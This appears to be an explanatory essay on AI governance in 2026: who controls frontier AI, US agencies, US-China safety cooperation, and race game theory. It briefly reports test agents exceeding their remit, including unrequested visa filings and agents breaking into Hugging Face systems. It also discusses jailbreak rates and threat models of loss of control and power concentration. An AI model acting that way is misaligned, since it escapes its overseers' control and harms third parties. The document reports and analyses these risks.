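# International cooperation, transparency, and civilian or military control of advanced AI

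## Who controls advanced AI today, and what could go wrong?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. In 2026 private companies build nearly all of it, mostly in the United States and China. Governments buy it, test some of it and argue over how much they should direct it. Three measures come up repeatedly: cooperation on safety between rival states, openness about what developers and states are building, and civilian rather than military control of the technology. Each has serious opponents. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in which danger people fear most and whom they trust to control the technology.

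### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, have the model predict each next fragment in trillions of words of text, and adjust the weights slightly after each error. Further training rewards useful answers and successful work on tasks such as programming. Many developers then turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, so that it can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and engineers can infer only a little of it from the weights, so they learn what a model will do mainly by testing it.

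Training takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training this model would take about 7,000 years on one such chip, or 26 days on 100,000 of them.

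Those chips cost billions of dollars, which is why there are so few leading developers. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the best chips to China. Chinese developers have stayed close behind with older or domestic chips, more efficient methods and a large supply of engineers.

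Finished weights, by contrast, are cheap to copy. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model fits on a single disk. A thief who takes that file gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Once a developer publishes its weights, as several Chinese firms do, nobody can recall them.

### Four dangers

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that agents being tested by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August 2026. This case meets only the first half of the definition, since MeriTalk gives no sign that Anthropic was unable to shut the agents down, and it was milder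 than the break-ins by other test agents that year. The larger fear is that agents will act too fast, too widely or too covertly for anyone to correct them.

Third parties can misuse AI even when the model does not malfunction, because the harm comes from what they ask it to do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Iran's government had used its models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. It also said that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to trace Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) is a second-hand source for both claims, which rest on Anthropic's own evidence that outsiders cannot easily check.

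Testers look for the same danger in chemistry. Scale AI, a private data and testing company, worked with the US government's testing centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. They mostly answered questions even when they recognised them as risky. Making a working weapon takes more than correct answers on paper, so the results are better evidence about safeguards than about what a novice could make.

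War or crisis between states is a third danger. A government might misread a rival's AI programme, or mistake a stray AI agent's actions for a deliberate attack. It might also strike first because it expects to fall permanently behind. No war is known to have started this way, and the best-documented parallel involves an older automated system. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He had minutes to decide, and people in his position may have even less time if militaries hand more of their analysis to AI.

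The last danger is concentration of power. A small group, such as a company's leadership, a ruling party or a president's staff, could gain lasting control by using AI for work that once required many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can resign, but a ruler who replaces them with software no longer faces those checks. Police in China's Xinjiang region have used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine phone, camera and checkpoint records and flag people, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims, for questioning or detention. The police still needed a very large force to act on the system's results, but they might need far fewer people with more capable systems.

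People want different things from whoever controls advanced AI, depending on which of these dangers they fear most. Those who mainly fear theft and misuse will value secrecy and guards, which armies and intelligence services are good at providing. But that secrecy will seem like part of the problem to anyone more worried about an abuse of power or a fault that insiders have missed.

### What "civilian" can mean

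The phrase "civilian versus military" blurs the differences among private firms, civilian agencies, and military or intelligence bodies. A private firm answers to its owners, its customers, and the courts. Voters cannot dismiss its chief executive, and the firm largely decides what to disclose to the public.

Civilian authority means that a non-military government agency makes the decisions. For example, Congress created NASA in 1958 to run spaceflight outside the armed forces, while the Air Force kept its own space programme. Under military authority, a defence ministry or an armed service decides. Intelligence agencies are a separate case because they share the military's habits of secrecy, but many sit outside its chain of command.

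"Civilian control of the military" is different from civilian control of AI. It means that elected leaders command the armed forces. The US president is a civilian and the commander-in-chief, and another civilian runs the Pentagon. An AI project inside the Pentagon would therefore fully satisfy this principle, but it would still be a military project with military aims and secrecy.

### Who decides in the United States

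Some official names need explaining because on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new terms refer to the same technology.

Developers hold most of the power. They choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and no federal agency licenses frontier models. On the day of the renaming order, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* explains that signing was voluntary and that the text seems to carry no legal force.

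The government's own testers work at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a civilian agency with very little authority. It tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot stop a release.

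CAISSI is also weak by its own standards. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found in November 2026 that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Outsiders also cannot judge the rules for federal testing, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

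The Pentagon is mainly a customer for advanced AI. Private firms supply the frontier models, so contracts do much to determine how the armed forces may use them, and Anthropic and the Pentagon have fallen out over those terms. The Pentagon's AI office, which dates from 2021, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office supports the Maven Smart System, which brings military data together for commanders, and its chief describes the goal as "decisive military superiority across every domain".

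### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a body to coordinate all this on 4 October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force is to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, as the president put it in the post that the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Press accounts of its charter, which the Hindustan Times summarises in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, name these people among others:

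| Person | Post | Place in the Force | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair | Intelligence |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair | Civilian agency |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary of defense for research and engineering | Vice chair | Military |
| Scott Kupor | Director, Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair | Civilian agency |
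| JD Vance | Vice President | Member | Elected office |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense Secretary | Member | Military |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser | Outside participant | None |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside participant | None |

The list raises a question about institutional balance, but not about civilian control of the military, because no serving officer appears on it. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's appointment puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad domestic technology and economic policy. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael, from the Pentagon, will build the system through which AI companies report hacks, breaches and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

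Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that these appointments present model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Clayton begins his case for his role with espionage, arguing that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have real technical ability and that the United States must stay ahead of them. He also cites the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company office. But Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, uses financial regulation as his model for AI oversight, and in that field supervisors and banks worked out risk rules together. His appointment alone does not show how secretive the Force will be.

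The Force has less power than its language suggests. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat", and the Force's leaders have warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but the published material describes a body that coordinates and recommends. Any punishment would have to come from agencies with legal powers, such as Ferguson's commission or the Justice Department. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a separate task force to organise its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorised the Force. Because the Force rests on a president's decision alone, a president can also dissolve it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, a post that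 Stephen Miller took over from Susie Wiles on 9 November, according to CBS News's *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Stan, the adoption on 15 October gave the Force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump. The report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches.

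No such report appears to have become public by early December 2026. At its first meeting the Force commissioned a separate study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws. Its most concrete product so far is a timetable from a meeting with the accord's signatories on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date. The accord still rests on the companies' word, as it did in September, but outsiders can now see whether the companies miss a date.

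### Britain and China

Britain's civilian testing body, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget of CAISSI, which implies some $80 million a year, but not much more power. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the science and technology ministry. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and does not regulate them. Most of those developers are American, and London-based Google DeepMind has a Californian parent, so the institute depends heavily on foreign companies' willingness to give it access to their models.

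The distinction between private, civilian and military control applies less well to China, because the Communist Party has authority over all three. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek are private companies that compete hard with one another. But the party keeps committees inside most large firms, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in some of their subsidiaries. The Cyberspace Administration, both a party office and a state agency, requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. A 2017 law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

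China's army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, rather than to the civilian ministries. Under a policy Beijing calls military-civil fusion, the army draws on private firms and universities for technology. Chinese AI companies mostly sell to consumers and businesses and pursue profit, so the policy does not make every one of them a branch of the army. But a Chinese firm that wanted to refuse the army would have no independent court to turn to, and foreign governments cannot see how much of the leading firms' best work the army already uses.

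## Why would rival states work together on AI safety?

Cooperation on AI safety can range from two governments comparing test methods to a joint halt on the most dangerous research. Most arguments for it are based on self-interest rather than goodwill, on the grounds that the United States and China would each be safer if the other handled AI more carefully. Several of these arguments would apply even if both countries kept competing as hard as they can. Another concerns the competition itself and works only under certain conditions, which are easier to see with numbers.

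### Dangers that both sides share

An AI agent running in one country can accidentally damage a hospital network in another, and anyone can copy a published model abroad within minutes. If no country can fully shield itself at home, each government has a stake in how carefully its rivals' developers work. The Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) supports this with US government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, versus 8% for comparable American systems. The model dates from 2025 and the testers work for a rival government, but the gap is wide enough to explain why Americans might care about Chinese safety testing.

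There is less evidence that countries need each other's help once something goes wrong. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent being tested reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the episode as a sign of how much international cooperation matters in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). But anyone can download Z.ai's open models, so using one required no contact between governments, and OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American.

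Another argument is that states can share safety findings and still use them, unlike chips. If Chinese researchers learn how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests, American developers can use the method too, and China loses nothing. China even benefits, because AI accidents in the United States can also harm China.

This argument applies only to methods that add much more to safety than to a model's abilities. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he would want even an adversary to adopt. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cautions that much safety technology has other uses, and Sheehan concedes that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it.

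The exchange would also be uneven at first. Knight and Singer think China lacks the technical means America has to measure catastrophic risks, though they mention that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven risk areas in 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Sheehan thinks Americans have more to learn from China's experience with regulation, including its system for registering and testing models.

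Both governments also fear attacks by nonstate groups. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of agreeing on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote him in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, and put weapons misuse and cyberattacks on their short list of topics. Xiao calls misuse by such groups the clearest opening for early cooperation. The reasoning is that terrorists or criminals could use either country's models against either country, and neither government would gain.

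That holds only while both governments see these attackers as more of a threat than an asset, and some states shelter hackers who attack their rivals. Commercial interests also get in the way. Chinese firms publish their models' weights to win users around the world, and published weights are the easiest way for a criminal group to obtain a capable model. The talks that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would leave these weights available. Experts could discuss how to make open models more secure, but MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press Beijing to restrict the models, because China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

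Rival states might work together on AI safety because a misread incident could turn into a crisis. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. If a Chinese company's AI agent malfunctioned and broke into an American power grid, the intrusion would be real, unlike the false missile alarm Petrov faced in 1983, and only the motive would be in doubt. Xiao proposes that agencies on both sides name emergency contact points in advance.

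A phone call blaming a malfunction would help only if the other side had some reason to believe it, since a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Contacts who already know each other and can exchange technical evidence are more likely to be believed. Still, the proposal requires little of either country, since neither has to slow its research or reveal how its models work.

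### The pressure to cut care

In an AI race, each side cuts time or care because it fears that the other will get there first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how this speed harms safety work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches capable people at most intellectual work.) If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computers away from safety research, and it makes test results less useful, since a warning does little for a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped.

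Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that progress in AI can help. But part of the work is passing laws, negotiating with rivals and adapting institutions, and faster models do not speed up parliamentary deliberation.

Even careful states can endanger each other if they disagree about what is safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several actors can go ahead alone, so the least cautious of them decides what happens to everyone.

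If both sides held back, neither would have to fear falling behind because it spent an extra month on testing. But a state can want mutual restraint and still refuse to hold back first. Or it can want the other side to hold back while it races ahead itself. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these cases.

### Racing and restraint in numbers

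In a simple model, two states, A and B, must each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. If only one races, it wins a large prize unless its haste causes a disaster, which happens with probability r. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| What the states do | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 5(1−r) | 0 |
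| A restrains, B races | 0 | 5(1−r) |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

A state that races alone gets 5 if nothing goes wrong and 0 after a disaster, so it averages 5(1−r), where r is the probability of disaster. Racing alone beats mutual restraint when 5(1−r) is greater than 3, which means when r is below 0.4.

Suppose r is 0.2. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Perfect inspections would not solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B was restraining. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a heavy penalty for racing.

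At r = 0.6, the lone racer expects a payoff of only 2. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. A's average payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1−p) = p + 1 from racing. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least 50%.

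For any r above 0.4, the confidence A needs is 1/(5r−1):

| Probability of disaster, r | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence that makes restraint worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | None is enough |
| 0.4 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | About 33% |

In a trust dilemma, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, two states can both show restraint without the threat of a penalty if each sees enough of the other's conduct to be confident enough that the other will do the same. But mutual racing is also stable, so two states that would both rather stop can keep racing out of suspicion.

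### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known argument that the real contest is a trust dilemma. It uses "superintelligence" in the academic rather than the official American sense, to mean AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a similar programme for AGI.

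Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of people who favour a race to superintelligence and argue that these premises imply the race would be self-defeating. The first premise is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, it would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to catch up, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents. The second is that states understand this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises.

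One reason to cooperate is that a race to build advanced AI could lead to war. A state that expects its rival to gain total military superiority has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. The leading state could avoid an attack if the other did not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the size of the buildings and the power they draw would make that hard. Or the other state might not attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no spare time for safety.

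Rival states might also cooperate to avoid losing control of AI. A system that could defeat any army would threaten the state that built it if that state could no longer control it. The sudden leap in ability that creates the military advantage also makes control difficult, because methods that worked on earlier models may fail and engineers have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race make loss of control more likely and more destructive, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

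The third danger is domestic, and it remains even if the engineers succeed. Whoever directed the system would have the same decisive advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a secret American project to defend democracy against China could end it in the United States.

They reason that, given these dangers, each state would rather have no superintelligence than race for it, and that a state has no reason to build it if it trusts its rival to hold back. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states cooperate, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone, which leaves its rival with 0. With those figures, restraint is the better choice once a state is about 11% confident that its rival will also hold back. This is why they think even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement.

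Their conclusion depends heavily on the premise that states mainly want to survive. In the worked example above, winning alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint 3. But a state that cares only about its security gains little from defeating a rival that is not threatening it. If winning alone is worth only 3, racing alone never beats mutual restraint at any risk above zero. If it is worth 10, for a government that wants dominance for its own sake, racing alone is better until the risk r reaches 0.7.

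Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state that puts survival first still builds the system. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be the safer choice if an agreement could bring the 20% risk below 10%, and Katzke and Futerman hope that one can.

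### When governments doubt the danger

Much then depends on how governments judge the risk, and few people would put r as high as 40%. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. But in the worked example, disaster is no worse than falling behind. If disaster counts as −15 instead of 0, racing alone yields 5 − 20r on average, which is below 3 once r exceeds 10%. Even then, the researchers would be roughly evenly divided over which game the two countries are playing.

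Politicians may put the risk lower still. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Katzke and Futerman's partial answer is that a government that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to race for it. But a government can believe that winning the race would bring great benefits without believing that superintelligence is dangerous. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would pursue the goals its makers intended. Leaders who think this way are in the top row of the table, and better information about China's restraint would not change their choice.

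A single government that would race whatever its rival does is enough to make both race. Suppose that A puts the danger, r, at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.2, low enough that B will race regardless. If A knows this, it can only choose between a payoff of 0 for holding back and 1 for racing, so it races too, despite its fears. The two governments would have to bring their estimates of the danger closer together before a treaty or an inspection could help. Joint research on the risks may therefore be useful beyond its technical results, if it gives both governments evidence that they accept.

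The other two dangers in "The Manhattan Trap" do not depend on doubts about whether engineers can control the system. A president with no such doubts might still fear a Chinese attack on it. Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China would attack, since both countries have nuclear weapons and a rival's research can look harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Concentration of power is a weaker deterrent because it threatens the country more than the people who expect to hold the power, and some leaders might even see it as a benefit.

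Formal models of the AI race reach opposite results, largely because their assumptions differ. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security rises with its own AI capability and falls with its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for disaster, which is a large part of why it gives this result.

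In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. They ask how bad that disaster would have to be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to prefer pausing. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that both race if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is clearly ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

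Roussel and colleagues think that governments are moving towards restraint because they take loss of control more seriously than before. Most of their evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. They also assume that both states know how harmful a disaster would be, so their model does not cover cases where one government is confident and the other is worried. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper with Rendall, so the three works are not independent.

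The United States and China may not yet be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to build it first, and they think Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls doesn't fit a consistent policy of racing either. They fear that talk of a race could start one. Since agreed limits on AI may prove impossible to verify, they put more hope in joint safety research, which would raise the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to keep control of it. Others respond to the same problem by arguing that one country should keep a long lead.

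### The American and Chinese cases in 2026

Most writers who addressed governments in 2026 set the trust dilemma aside, assumed that states would compete, and argued that shared dangers were reason to cooperate anyway. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published a week before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander cited the limited release of Claude Mythos as the reason to restart official talks. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public after the model found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Trump and Xi did agree to hold talks, but the purpose of those talks remained unsettled.

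Knight and Singer want the two countries to agree on a small set of severe dangers and good ways to test for them, while keeping the test questions and attack methods secret. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers under shared safety standards. But aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, and the US testing centre CAISI has no such power over AI models.

Gene editing is another precedent cited for cooperation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules closer to those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. This suggests that Beijing will sometimes adopt foreign safety standards for its own reasons. But editing embryos offered China no obvious strategic advantage, so it had much less to give up than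 it would with AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both sides to exchange information regularly on cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable systems. This would be narrower than a negotiation, since neither side would owe the other anything in return. They cite 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They argue that each side already favoured that restraint for its own reasons, so the two had only to negotiate the announcement. Two other American analysts ask for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

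Sheehan calls the modest approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own security whatever the other does. He still wants the two sides to talk, because without information each will assume the other has abandoned safety to win. In the terms of the worked example, talks could raise p even if neither side promised anything.

Xiao agrees with the Americans about terrorists, criminals and the need for technical exchange, but explains the lack of progress differently. Knight and Singer stress what China still has to build, such as better safeguards and stronger testing. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and puts much of the blame on Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and treating China's progress as a threat. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not having set out a public agenda for the talks. Xiao's own agenda is wider than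 the American ones and includes voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations, the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs.

The sharpest difference is over export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep them out of the talks, and Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety work only in exchange for chips. Xiao does not propose that trade, but asks Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting and to stop describing every advance in AI as a move in a contest. This would suit Beijing, whose developers want fewer restrictions. It also makes some sense in a trust dilemma, since a government that has just been sanctioned has less reason to expect restraint from the country that sanctioned it.

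## Would it be safer for one country to stay ahead?

Some people who fear a careless race want one country, in practice the United States, to get far enough ahead that it can be careful whatever China does. They prefer this to relying on cooperation to slow the race. The strategy doesn't require trusting China, but it does require a long lead and a leading country that will use that lead for safety.

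### The argument for a lead

Jay Clayton told The Wall Street Journal when he became head of the Super Intelligence Force that "the risk of not being first is high". According to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026), he argued that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that coming first would help the country deal with them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was partly answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

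Bessent's claim is strongest if winning once means winning for good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this winner-takes-all story, which it says underlies much of American chip policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the fullest case for a lead without relying on that story. It describes a continuing contest and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

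Anthropic's main example is its model Claude Mythos, which can link software weaknesses into working attacks. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the weaknesses. Instead, Firefox's developers got early access and fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic is describing its own product and would gain from limits on its Chinese competitors, but the example does show that a lead of a few months can matter.

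Anthropic shares the worry that a close race makes developers less careful, and it expects such a race to make governments hesitate to regulate. It therefore wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It also says Chinese developers are less careful to begin with, citing its own count that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025.

Others doubt that China would keep an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that nobody could force them to comply. American officials see bad faith in distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September, three US security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments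 of text) from American models, possibly with their government's knowledge. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent calls distillation "a polite scientific word for steal". But companies' evasion of American firms' access rules is limited evidence of how Beijing would treat a promise made by Xi Jinping.

Some also suspect that China might use safety talks to win relief from export controls, the trade that Sheehan would refuse. China responded to new chip restrictions in November by asking for "consultation and cooperation", but it did not publicly offer safety work in exchange for chips.

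Chris McGuire, who wants agreed limits on Chinese AI, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. A country that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place. McGuire still sees some use in dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a limited step meant to keep rivals from misreading each other.

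### How long is the lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, but said such estimates were uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the gap in January 2026. Epoch combined results from many tests into a single scale, then counted how long Chinese developers took to match each score an American model had reached. Since 2023 this had taken 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

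This figure is almost a year old and covers only models that outsiders can test. Developers on either side may have better models that they haven't released. Distillation may also help a model more on familiar tests than on new work. If so, the real gap would be longer.

The gap in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Chinese developers have stayed closer than that partly by renting or smuggling American chips and by distilling American models.

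Whether a lead buys enough time depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops building more capable models while it carries out a safety programme. Its rival keeps going at the same speed. If the programme takes three months, the leader finishes it with a month to spare. If it takes nine, the rival draws level after four months and is five months ahead by the end. Here are the same two programmes with longer leads:

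| Lead at the start | After a three-month programme | After a nine-month programme |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month ahead | 5 months behind |
| 7 months | 4 months ahead | 2 months behind |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed, a nine-month programme would shorten its lead by 4.5 months, so a leader that started seven months ahead would still be ahead at the end. The rival might slow down too if much of its progress comes from copying the leader. But a leader that isn't sure whether it is two or six months ahead can't safely begin even the three-month programme. Each new generation of models may also need its own safety work, and the leader may not be able to regain the time it used on the previous one.

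A bigger problem with the example is that no single company controls the American lead. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it long before a Chinese company did. American developers can use the lead to take extra care only if they slow down together, through a law or an agreement. President Trump has resisted tighter regulation on the grounds that a slowdown could help Chinese firms, so for now the country has no plan to use its lead this way. American developers were already ahead in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

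However, some precautions would barely shorten the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate excludes a complete pause, which most of its supporters want only if China pauses too. If the estimate is roughly right, fear of losing to China is a poor argument against ordinary testing, even with a lead of four months.

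### Deterrence by sabotage

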